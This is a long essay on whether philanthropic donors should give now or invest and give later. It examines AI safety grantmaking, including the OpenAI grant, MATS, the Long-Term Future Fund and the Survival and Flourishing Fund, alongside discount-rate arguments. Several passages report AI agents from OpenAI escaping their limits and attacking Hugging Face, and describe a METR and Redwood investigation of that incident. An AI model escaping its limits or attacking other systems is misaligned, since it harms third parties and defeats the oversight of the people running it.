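Poor measurement can also hide a programme's benefits as well as its failures. Estimates of how many people will die because of USAID's closure range from none, according to Elon Musk, who helped to close it, to 14 million by 2030, according to a 2025 paper in the *Lancet*. Hindustan Times' *How many people are dying as a result of USAID's demise?* rejects both. The *Lancet* paper found that deaths fell fastest in countries that got more US aid per person, but deaths also fell fastest in the poorest countries, which got the most aid, so the effect of the aid is hard to isolate. The high estimates also assume that all of USAID's work stopped, although other agencies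 kept much of it going. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) uses data to the end of the fiscal year and estimates the death toll from lower spending at 500,000 to 1 million. The cuts also reduced funding for the health surveys that would have helped to settle the question. Private grants have the same problem as this government aid. A charity that has not been evaluated may be useless or excellent, so a lack of data is not a reason to assume that it is useless.

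### Why the failure rate cancels out

Suppose the critics are right and 90% of grants fail. Whether this favours waiting depends on how many will fail later. The good that a dollar does, *v* in the earlier inequality, equals *s* × *b*, where *s* is the share of grants that succeed and *b* is the good per dollar of a successful grant. Waiting then does more good when

*p* × (1 + *r*)ᵀ × *s*ₜ × *b*ₜ > *s*₀ × *b*₀.

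If 90% of grants fail today and 90% will fail in ten years, *s* is 0.1 on both sides and cancels out.

The table below applies this to $10 million, which the donor either grants now or invests for ten years at 7%. If invested, the money has an 80% chance of surviving and still going to its purpose, so the expected later sum is $15.7 million. The table treats a successful grant as equally valuable per dollar in either year.

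| Share that fails now | Share that fails in ten years | Money in successful grants if given now | Money in successful grants if given later | Later sum as a multiple of the sum now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $5.0 million | $7.9 million | 1.6 |
| 90% | 90% | $1.0 million | $1.6 million | 1.6 |
| 80% | 80% | $2.0 million | $3.1 million | 1.6 |
| 90% | 80% | $1.0 million | $3.1 million | 3.1 |
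| 90% | 95% | $1.0 million | $0.8 million | 0.8 |

If the failure rate stays constant, whether at 50% or 90%, waiting achieves 1.6 times as much as giving now, entirely because of investment returns. If the donor chooses better later, the multiple rises to 3.1. If the donor chooses worse, waiting can achieve less than giving now, even after ten years of good returns.

A high failure rate leaves more room for improvement. Cutting failures from 90% to 80% doubles the number of successes, while cutting them from 20% to 10% adds only an eighth. But donors can often improve today by hiring better advisers or giving through someone with a better record. In the table, a donor who chooses better now puts $2.0 million into successful grants, compared with $1.6 million for one who waits ten years and then chooses as badly as before.

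Donors to global health can already get good advice. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). AI safety has no equivalent of a cost per life saved, so its donors have a harder time telling good advice from bad.

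Donors could make better choices with time, as evaluations accumulate. A donor who had waited for the results of the Gates teaching programme would have known not to copy it, though only because someone else had paid to try it. Donors' options could also get worse as the best opportunities are used up. At the Berkeley talk described in *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, a GiveWell speaker said that childhood vaccination was the most cost-effective charity in the 1960s, but that by 2013 about 80% of children had their vaccines and most of the rest were very hard to reach.

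The other meanings of waste give even less support to waiting. If a grant does far less good than the best alternative, the donor can make the better grant today. If a grant would only replace another funder's money, waiting helps only if that funder is likely to leave or run out of money. If the average grant does harm, investing first increases the harm because the donor will have more money to give. A donor who believes that and doesn't expect to find better recipients should not give the money to charity now or later.

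## What AI safety grants have achieved

Most AI safety grants aim to prevent a disaster that has not happened. If it never happens, nobody will know whether the grants helped or the danger was always small. Malaria kills people every year, so a funder of bed nets can count deaths and adjust its approach. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that AI safety funders get much less feedback, because some of the harms they worry about may only appear in the future.

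Funders count what they can see, such as papers, course graduates and meetings with legislators. These show that the recipient did some work, but even a much-cited paper may do nothing to make AI safer. It can also take years to see that research was useful. Even when a project clearly succeeds, it might have happened without the grant, because another funder might have paid for it or the same people might have done the work at an AI company. The people who know most about a grant are usually those who made or received it, and they may be biased because they want it to have succeeded.

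### The $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended the most disputed grant in the field: $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with another board member.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and much less from how OpenAI used the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

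Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined, according to Hoffman (2017) in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

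In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit board. It then released GPT-3, the model that led to ChatGPT, without publishing the source code (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025).

Defenders of the grant can say that Open Philanthropy recognized OpenAI as one of the most important companies in the world years before most people had heard of it, and got a board seat there for $30 million. What Karnofsky achieved on the board is much less clear. Someone who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky said in an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, that he had pushed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. This person named no decision that Karnofsky had changed, and said that influence on a board is hard to prove and that the law might limit what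 people could share.

Critics say the grant helped a company that sped up the race to build advanced AI. Karnofsky himself has said that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad, all else being equal. How much the grant contributed depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to the Chronicle. If that total includes the full $30 million grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about 22% of it.

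Participants in the online discussion disagreed about whether this mattered. The person who had talked to Karnofsky thought that OpenAI would simply have raised its next funding round sooner, or that its other early donors would have given more. Another participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing an extremely impressive model. OpenAI would then have had a 66% chance of at least one such model with $107 million, and a 75% chance with $137 million. But its original backers had also promised up to $1 billion, and if OpenAI could have used all of that, its chance would have been above 99.9% with or without the grant. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but the comparison shows that the grant did much more to speed up OpenAI if other money was hard to get.

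Hoffman criticized the grant for a different reason. He thought $30 million was too little to matter much to OpenAI, and that the real benefit was the endorsement of Open Philanthropy, a funder known for its concern about safety. This could have helped with recruitment, since many leading researchers who joined OpenAI were afraid of uncontrolled AI. However, OpenAI had already hired nine of the first ten researchers it approached before Open Philanthropy gave it anything.

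Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties make Open Philanthropy a poor judge of the grant, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake. Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant in depth after three years and assess whether OpenAI had become "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks". People who care about AI safety still disagree about whether it did. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would be important, but there is little public evidence that the board seat made OpenAI safer.

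### Investigators for an emergency

Redwood Research and METR have a stronger case. Redwood studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they try to get around their safeguards. In November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it received $36 million from Coefficient Giving, as Smith reported.

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check what its models had done on the affected networks. OpenAI (2026) said it was also working with METR and Redwood on an outside assessment of the models' behavior. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their report and OpenAI's own both came out on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

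Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He is praising his own grants, but he is probably right. OpenAI turned to two nonprofits to study the models' behaviour even though it had already hired a commercial security firm. If OpenAI had paid the investigators, readers would also have more reason to doubt their report.

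The timing of this funding matters to donors who are thinking of waiting, because in July 2026 no amount of money could have built a team with the necessary experience in a few weeks. The investigators were available because donors had funded them earlier, when it was unclear what they would be needed for.

Still, the investigation explained a breach but did not prevent it, and the investigators could work inside OpenAI only because OpenAI let them in. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also warns that if the next wave of donations comes from shareholders in AI companies, outside investigators' budgets will depend on the value of the companies they investigate.

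### Training researchers

MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, cites this as one of its successes.

The 80% figure is encouraging, but it overstates MATS's effect because applicants usually want to work on AI safety already. If 60 out of 100 alumni would have found AI safety jobs anyway, MATS added 20 people to the field, not 80. It may also have made the other 60 better at their work, which the figure doesn't measure. Comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out would give a much better estimate. The 80% also includes jobs at AI companies, which donors may not want to count if they think those companies are making things worse.

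Experienced grant evaluators disagree about the value of training people for AI safety work. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) reports that he gave training low priority when he helped allocate Jaan Tallinn's money that year, because he saw plenty of good direct work to fund and expected others to pay for training. He accepted that training looks more attractive if a lot of new money is about to arrive.

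### A lobbying group that closed

The Center for AI Policy worked in Washington to persuade Congress to regulate advanced AI. Donors gave it about $2 million. All five of the field's main institutional funders then declined to fund it, and in June 2025 it stopped work because it could no longer pay its staff.

It is hard to say whether this was a failed grant. When Open Philanthropy rejected the group, it praised its policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than it had first thought. But it doubted the group's political skill and said several organisations were doing good work in the same area, with too few donors to support them all. It did not say how many meetings, amendments or news stories would have been enough. The group's director complained that he had never known what his funders expected for their $2 million, and said he might otherwise have changed the group's plans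 or turned the job down.

The complaint comes from a rejected applicant, but the problem is real. A law may pass or fail regardless of how well a lobbying group works. Unless the funder and the group agree in advance on what would count as progress, neither can learn much from the result.

### A review of 23 small grants

Reviewing a whole set of grants is more informative than citing individual cases, which are easy to cherry-pick. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews 23 grants that the fund had made at least two years earlier, many of them for AI safety or for building the community around it.

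| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. If the six grants with unknown outcomes all went well, the figure would be 74%. Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first sight, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. People who had already done similar work tended to do much better than people trying something new.

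These ratings measure grants against expectations, which is a much easier test than whether they reduced the risk from AI. For example, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant better than expected, but said its real value depended on whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or donor, or changed society more broadly, which nobody knew.

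The review relied mainly on short web searches. Some recipients who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished work or work that was hard to find. Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and kept most of the individual ratings private to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. The fund has since changed a lot, so its record from 2018 and 2019 is weak evidence about its grants today.

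The Long-Term Future Fund's more recent grants are harder for outsiders to check. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked it not to publish anything about their grants. Over the next eleven months, 13 recipients made the same request, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former manager who pushed for letting recipients opt out of publication argues that it brought in better applications. Another manager has said that the fund commissioned some evaluations of its past grants, was unhappy with the results, and wanted outside groups to do most of the later evaluations.

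### How funders choose

The people who choose AI safety grants often have little time to do it. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund generally work on it for 3 to 10 hours a week, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. One manager takes the lead on each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. The scores are personal judgements, but they make applications easy to rank. The fund pays if the average score meets a threshold, which used to be between 2.0 and 2.5 and was later raised to 2.9.

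The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate system to allocate Tallinn's money. It recruits outside evaluators, called recommenders, who estimate how much good the first dollars to each applicant would do and how quickly the value falls as the applicant gets more. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how far to trust each recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. In 2025 twelve recommenders took part and the fund recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About 86% of the money went to AI, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

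One recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the fund had promised 30 hours of work and then required far more. One task was to spend an hour rating 150 to 200 applications from 0 to 4, at 18 to 24 seconds each, to decide which ones to look into. If all twelve recommenders in 2025 had stopped at 30 hours, they would have allocated about $95,000 per person-hour. Zvi also worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025, but still could not properly investigate every application that looked exciting and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. He warns readers to do their own research before giving large sums on his advice.

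An applicant's chances also depend on who is judging. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders worked in three separate groups. One group recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, and another recommended just over $1 million. Some of that gap may arise because an applicant who gets plenty of money from one group needs less from the others. But the fund also warns past recipients that they may not be funded again, because recommenders change every round and new ones may see an application differently.

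The director of the Center for AI Policy wanted funders to publish scoring rules, as government homelessness programmes do. A shelter might earn a set number of points for providing as many apartments as it promised. Funders could still overrule the score if they explained why. One AI safety grantmaker objected that lobbying groups would chase points by booking hundreds of useless meetings with junior staff. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how much each grant reduced the chance of catastrophe, but came to think such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement.

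Written rules would make funders state what they value and help applicants spot bad decisions, but they would not ensure that funders measure the right things. Homeless people need housing, so counting apartments comes close to measuring whether a homelessness program works. Nobody knows how much a meeting with a congressional aide reduces the risk from AI, so a funder could score meetings consistently and still fund the wrong groups.

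### Coefficient Giving's claim about outside donors

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient Giving listed its successes. It had paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability that developers and government institutes use on new models before release. It had supported Epoch AI, whose data the UK government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited, and BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained more than 4,500 people. It also pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute now does the kind of research that Redwood pioneered.

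Governments and companies have taken up some of this work, which is better evidence of the grants' effect than a count of papers. But Coefficient Giving picked the examples itself and did not estimate how much they reduced the risk. Its most famous grant, to OpenAI, is not on the list. It admitted one mistake, being slow to expand its technical safety grants as AI improved, and said it was glad that a smaller independent fund had paid for such work in the meantime.

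Coefficient Giving also said that the grants it could recommend to new donors were typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the ones Good Ventures would make with a little more money. It gave reasons for this range but no calculation, so readers can only judge whether the reasons make sense.

Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, including some to conservative policy groups, which leaves other donors very good opportunities. Many organisations also don't want most of their money to come from one donor, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar.

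The matching dollar adds less than it seems to, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else. Suppose a marginal Good Ventures dollar does 1 unit of good and the funded organisation does *v* units per dollar. The outside donor's dollar does *v* units directly, and moving the Good Ventures dollar gains another *v* − 1, for a total of 2*v* − 1. For the total to reach 2 units, the organisation has to be 1.5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, and for it to reach 5, 3 times as good. Matching therefore increases the value of a good choice but adds nothing if the organisation is only as good as the marginal grant.

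Coefficient Giving also argued that the whole field is underfunded. This is a reason to give to AI safety, but it applies equally to Good Ventures' next dollar, so it can't explain why an outside donor would do better than Good Ventures.

An outside estimate gives some support to the lower part of the range. After an earlier round, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that groups in areas Good Ventures had stopped funding faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. This was also a personal judgement, but the recommender had just compared the applications.

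Coefficient Giving has an interest in the claim because it wants to advise more donors. According to Stanford PACS (2026), it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2025, across all causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it doesn't charge for its advice, so it gains influence rather than fees. The claim is also slightly embarrassing for Coefficient Giving, since it implies that its main donor leaves much better grants unfunded. It is reasonable to believe that outside donors can often do better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, but the number 5 deserves little weight without a list of the grants behind it.

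### Whether the money bought the wrong things

Some critics think AI safety donors have funded one narrow view of AI. Campos and Schiff describe how a few early groups, including MIRI, shaped the field's ideas even though only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Other scholars have called the result a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff also contrast AI safety, which a small elite has led, with the climate change and animal welfare movements, which early on presented their causes as social problems rather than mainly technical ones. They think AI safety could learn from those movements.

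The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to broaden its giving. In 2025, one of its three groups of recommenders focused on fairness and people whom AI might leave behind. That group recommended $1.8 million, about 5% of the total. The fund had planned $2 to $4 million for it.

Some people in the AI industry make a more basic objection, that the fears are exaggerated. If they are right, even well-run advocacy does harm when it succeeds, because it needlessly slows useful technology. Berger replied in his interview with Smith that events are now confirming what his colleagues predicted years ago. The Hugging Face breach partly supports him, because agents escaped their limits and attacked another company. It doesn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that any particular law would prevent one.

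People who take the danger seriously also disagree about what to fund. The director of the Center for AI Policy estimated that AI governance in the US had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that most of the researchers' proposals failed because nobody was pressing Congress to adopt them. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund was less keen on advocacy because the fund's more speculative advocacy grants had rarely succeeded, though it had not made many. Other funders have continued to back policy groups. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, more than five times what it recommended for MATS.

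## When a later gift does more good than one today

A donor who waits gains investment returns, but loses if good opportunities become more expensive or the money disappears or is diverted. As before, *r* is the yearly real return. Let *g* be the yearly growth in the cost of doing a given amount of good, and *h* the yearly chance that the money disappears or is used for another purpose.

After one year, each dollar has become 1 + *r* dollars, with a 1 − *h* chance of still being available. A unit of good now costs 1 + *g* times as much. If all three rates stay constant, waiting *t* years therefore multiplies the good done by

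[(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) / (1 + *g*)]ᵗ.

Waiting does more good when the part in brackets is above 1. For small rates, this is roughly when *r* is larger than *g* + *h*.

Suppose the money earns 7% a year, the cost of doing good rises by 4% a year, and there is a 2% yearly chance of losing the money. Each year of waiting then multiplies the expected good done by 1.0083 (1.07 ÷ 1.04 × 0.98), and waiting ten years multiplies it by about 1.09. An unfavorable change of one or two percentage points in any of these rates would remove the gain.

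| Return (*r*) | Growth in cost (*g*) | Chance of loss (*h*) | Good done after ten years, compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4% | 2% | 1.09 |
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.90 |
| 7% | 5% | 2% | 0.99 |
| 7% | 4% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 7% | 4% | 0% | 1.33 |
| 7% | 0% | 2% | 1.61 |

Nobody knows these rates to within a percentage point. *The case for investing to give later*, a 2020 essay by a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, gives some evidence on each. US shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation since 1926, but the US did better than most countries. Shares worldwide returned about 5% a year from 1900 to 2019.

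The essay put the chance of losing the money at between 0.1% a year, based on the risk of a global catastrophe, and 4% a year, based on how many US nonprofits close annually. It treated changes in the donor's values as a separate risk. Surveys of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, suggested that about 10% a year drift away from their original values. The essay's guess was that a committed donor could cut this to 2% by using a donor-advised fund and appointing several trustees.

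The growth rate of the cost of doing good, *g*, is the hardest rate to estimate. GiveWell's estimate for the cheapest way to save a life was $2,300 in both 2012 and 2019. By November 2025 its lowest figure was $3,500, a rise of about 7% a year since 2019, or about 3% after inflation. Some of that rise may come from changes in how GiveWell calculates its estimates. AI safety has no comparable figure, and its *g* could be much higher if new donors use up the best grants or advanced AI arrives soon.

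### Robin Hanson's two arguments

At the Berkeley talk in 2013, Hanson compared investment returns with economic growth. The benefit of giving money to a poor country today grows along with that country's economy, while invested money grows at the rate of return, which Hanson said had been higher than the economic growth rate for 3,000 years.

In *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, Scott Alexander compared giving $10,000 to Ethiopia now with investing it to give later. Given now and growing at 5% a year, it would become about $115,000 after fifty years, which he rounded up to $150,000 because more than one generation would benefit. Invested at 7%, it would become about $300,000. Giving now would therefore do more good only if charity became less than half as effective over the fifty years. That takes a decline of only 1.4% a year, though Alexander thought it was a high bar.

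Hanson soon decided that he had required too high a return from investments. In *If More Now, Less Later*, written just after the talk, he argued that returns only have to be positive, not higher than growth, provided that people will need help as badly in the future as they do today.

He started from how ordinary people save. Someone who saves a dollar gives up things that might have benefited them later, such as medicine, sleep or a new skill, because they expect the dollar and its returns to help them more. So if the people a charity helps are saving anything, or could borrow more and choose not to, they too must expect a dollar plus its returns to do more for them later than a dollar would today. That comparison already includes any later benefits of spending the dollar today.

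The assumption about saving and borrowing is weak because many very poor people would borrow more if anyone would lend to them. MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019) cites studies in which iron roofs earned poor households between 7% and 48% a year. A family that could borrow at 10% would often have bought the roof already. Hanson accepted that people who borrow at high rates might be better off with help now, but replied that a donor who waits can help more people if others will be in the same position later.

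His conclusion therefore depends on future needs. *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) describes a case where needs never change. A foundation has $100 million to treat an incurable disease, each treatment relieves one person for a year, the price stays at $100 forever, and investments earn 3% after inflation. It could buy a million treatments today, 1.3 million in ten years or 2 million in 24 years. But whenever it is about to spend, it could treat more people by waiting another year, so it never treats anybody.

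A reader of GiveWell's *Give now or give later?* (2011) pointed out that this is known as the Keeler–Cretin paradox. It arises whenever the three rates stay constant and favour waiting, because waiting is then worthwhile every year. A real foundation escapes the paradox because something eventually changes, such as its treatment becoming more expensive or somebody finding a cure.

MacAskill notes that the number of people in extreme poverty fell from 1.9 billion in 1990 to 1 billion in 2011. But the good a donation does depends on the cost of helping the next person, which can stay the same while the number of people in need falls. GiveWell's lowest cost per life saved was the same in 2019 as in 2012, even though poverty had fallen in between. Some problems are also growing. The US raised 1.8 billion animals for food in 1960 and 9.2 billion in 2015.

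The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence that opportunities run out. It cost $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, or about $27 per life. If that was the best buy of the 1970s and GiveWell's estimate of $3,500 per life is the best today, the cost of saving a life has risen by about 11% a year, faster than shares have grown. However, smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate, and comparing the greatest success of one period with an ordinary good option from another exaggerates the trend. MacAskill guesses that the best opportunities are getting worse, though he isn't sure.

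### Impatience in interest rates

Investors earn a return partly because most people dislike waiting. Economists describe this with the Ramsey equation:

*r* = *δ* + *ηc*.

Here *r* is again the real return, and *δ* (delta) is impatience, or how much less people value a benefit just because it comes a year later. Consumption per person grows at rate *c*, and *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2.

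Someone who saves a dollar will be a fraction *c* richer next year, so the dollar will be worth about *ηc* less to them. They discount it by a further *δ* because they have to wait. They keep saving until the return just offsets both reductions.

Climate economists have long argued about *δ*, because it largely determines how much future damage matters today. According to the CORE Econ textbook chapter *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth*, William Nordhaus inferred from market interest rates that people discount their own future by 3% a year, and he used a total rate of 4.3%. Nicholas Stern counted all generations equally and used 1.4%. $1 million of damage in a hundred years is worth about $15,000 today at Nordhaus's rate and about $249,000 at Stern's. Nordhaus's critics replied that being impatient about your own spending is no reason to care less about other people.

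The economist Philip Trammell (2018) argues in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* that donors who aren't impatient can do more good by waiting. RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, or *δ*. Suppose shares return 7% a year, of which 2 percentage points compensate investors for impatience. The other 5 are there because people are getting richer, which makes it more expensive to improve their lives by a given amount. A donor who isn't impatient earns the full 7% while the cost of helping rises by only 5% a year. By waiting ten years, this donor would do about 21% more good, and by waiting fifty years, about 2.6 times as much.

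A 2% yearly chance of losing the money would erase this gain. In the break-even formula, a 7% return, 5% cost growth and a 2% chance of loss give 0.99 after ten years. So patience alone is a good reason to wait only if the donor can keep the money very safe.

Trammell accepted that the cost of helping the very poorest might be rising by more than 7% a year, but argued that this could not last. If it did, doing a given amount of good by helping them would eventually cost more than doing it by giving money to ordinary investors, and a sensible donor would switch. He later developed the argument into a full model of how fast a patient fund should spend.

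One reader doubted that impatience explains interest rates, since financial advisers ask clients how much risk they can stand but rarely ask how impatient they are. Trammell agreed that this was the most likely way for his argument to fail. He cited research suggesting that people may discount the future because it is uncertain. He also cited research in which impatience explained differences in retirement saving better than attitudes to risk.

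Another reader pointed out that very safe investments have sometimes gained and sometimes lost value after inflation. If safe investments return 1%, consumption grows by 2% and *η* is 1, the Ramsey equation gives an impatience of −1%, which would mean that people prefer to wait. Much of the 7% return on shares is therefore probably compensation for risk. A donor can still earn this return, and can often take more risk than a family saving for retirement, but the fund may then be worth much less when it is needed.

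### Gifts that grow after the donor gives them

The benefits of a gift can also grow over time. Someone treated for an illness may earn more, pay for a child's schooling or start a business. Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, called this the "interest rate on empowering people" and guessed that it was higher than the interest on savings. He reasoned that donors, unlike lenders, aren't paid for supplying money, so good uses for donations probably go unfunded more often than good uses for loans. MacAskill cites estimated returns of 30% to 39% a year on cash grants to poor households.

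In *Giving now vs. later*, the researcher Paul Christiano (2013) explained that a gift's benefits grow quickly at first but gradually spread to more people, until they grow no faster than the world economy. If they kept growing at 30%, a few small gifts would eventually account for most of the world's wealth. Fast early growth therefore doesn't show that money should go out as fast as possible.

Suppose the early burst makes a gift *m* times as valuable, and the benefits then grow with the economy at a rate *w*. By some distant year *T*, a gift made today is worth *m*(1 + *w*)ᵀ. If the donor invests for *t* years first, the gift is worth (1 + *r*)ᵗ × *m* × (1 + *w*)ᵀ⁻ᵗ. Dividing the second by the first gives

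[(1 + *r*) / (1 + *w*)]ᵗ.

The burst does not by itself favor giving now, because a later gift gets one too. Waiting a year earns an extra year of investment returns and gives up a year of ordinary economic growth. Christiano concluded that donors should give now only if they expect *m* to shrink each year by more than the gap between returns and growth.

Wiblin (2015), in *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, gives an example in which a gift grows by 20% in its first year, 18% in the second and less each year after that, until the growth rate settles at 3%. Investments return 5%. Wiblin found that the invested money takes about 40 years to catch up with the gift.

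Carl Shulman objected that this compares giving with never giving. If the donor invests for one year and then gives, the later gift has its own burst, and by year nine it is worth $2.77 per original dollar, compared with $2.75 for the immediate gift. After 40 years, a dollar given at once is worth about $6.90, while a dollar invested for 32 years and then given is worth about $12.60.

This advantage is also easily lost. Wiblin found that waiting never catches up with giving now if the best opportunities get worse by 2% a year. The gap between a 5% return and 3% growth is just under 2%, so that decline cancels it. The comparison also counts benefits decades from now. Even with Wiblin's original numbers, someone who cares only about the next eight years would do more good by giving immediately.

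Donors lose control of their money once they give it, so they can't keep moving the gains to whatever looks most promising, as investors can. A family that gets a new roof through a donation, for example, will spend its extra income on its own needs, not on the most effective charity. MacAskill makes an exception for charities that raise money for other charities. He co-founded one, Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income. By its lowest estimate, each dollar it spent raised $6 for effective charities. If the new donors share the original donor's aims, some of that money can go toward recruiting more donors.

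Peter Hurford used this against Hanson in *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later*. Hurford imagined donors who earn $50,000 a year and give away 10%, and assumed that $10,000 of outreach recruits another such donor for life. A donor who invested the donations at 5% for seventy years could then pay for 320 recruits. A donor who paid for outreach immediately would gain a recruit every two years, and so would each recruit. The group would double every two years and reach 17 billion people by year seventy.

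Hurford's case for recruiting donors doesn't require their number to keep doubling, which he admitted is impossible because there aren't enough people. A single round of recruitment would be worthwhile at the cost he gives. Even if recruits drop out at 10% a year, each will give about $50,000 on average, five times the cost of recruiting them. But that cost is doubtful, because it should count only recruits who would not have given otherwise, and it will rise once the easiest people to persuade have joined. After that, the donor is back to comparing ordinary gifts with investments. One reader also pointed out that a donor could spend a little on recruitment now and save the rest.

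### Learning before giving

Waiting also gives donors time to find out what works, which could matter much more than investment returns. MacAskill calculates that investing a donation at 5% for thirty years makes it about 4.3 times as large. On his figures, a donor who switched from American life-saving programmes to malaria nets would do 2,000 times as much good. Few donors start out that badly informed, but in a young field even an expert may not know about an option ten times better than their current choice.

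In the break-even formula, learning lowers *g*. In an online discussion about whether people with shares in AI companies should donate now, one person gave an example with made-up numbers. In it, $1 for your favourite project today is worth as much to you as $1.70 for the same project next year. But you might find a better project by then, so you would be just as happy with $1.40 next year that you could spend on anything. Waiting is then better if you expect a return above 40%, rather than the 70% you would need if you had to fund the same project. An ordinary share fund would still be expected to return far less than 40%.

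Others in the discussion replied that people will know more next year mainly because of what they do this year, so everyone learns more if donors spend more now. Having to choose a recipient also makes a donor examine the options more carefully. Karnofsky gave this as one of his reasons for donating every year, since he thought more carefully and realistically when his own money was at stake.

Christiano had already conceded much of this in *The best reason to give later* (2013). He expected the best opportunities donors could identify to improve quickly, because people had rigorously assessed only a tiny fraction of all opportunities. But he also thought that if everybody stopped giving, most of the learning would stop too. He suggested funding the small share of work that produces most of the knowledge now, such as research into which charities are effective, and saving most of the remaining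 money. That seems right where donors can distinguish this work from the rest, but in AI safety they often can't, because a team that tries out a new way of controlling AI models is doing safety work and learning about it at the same time.

Later the same year, in GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations* (2013), Karnofsky wrote that he too expected future opportunities to be better, even after allowing for the disadvantages of delay. GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life did not fall over the next six years. But *The case for investing to give later* cites an estimate that also converts other benefits into an equivalent number of lives saved. On that measure, the cost per life saved or equivalent through GiveWell's best option fell from $2,066 in 2012 to $443 in 2019, probably more because of learning than because new opportunities appeared.

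A donor can also wait for one exceptional opportunity, a strategy MacAskill calls "watch then pounce". In his example, the best current option does 1 unit of good per dollar and gets 20% worse every year. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new option worth 2 units appears. After seven years, there is a 52% chance that it has appeared, so waiting is worth about 1.04 units, slightly more than giving now, even before any investment returns.

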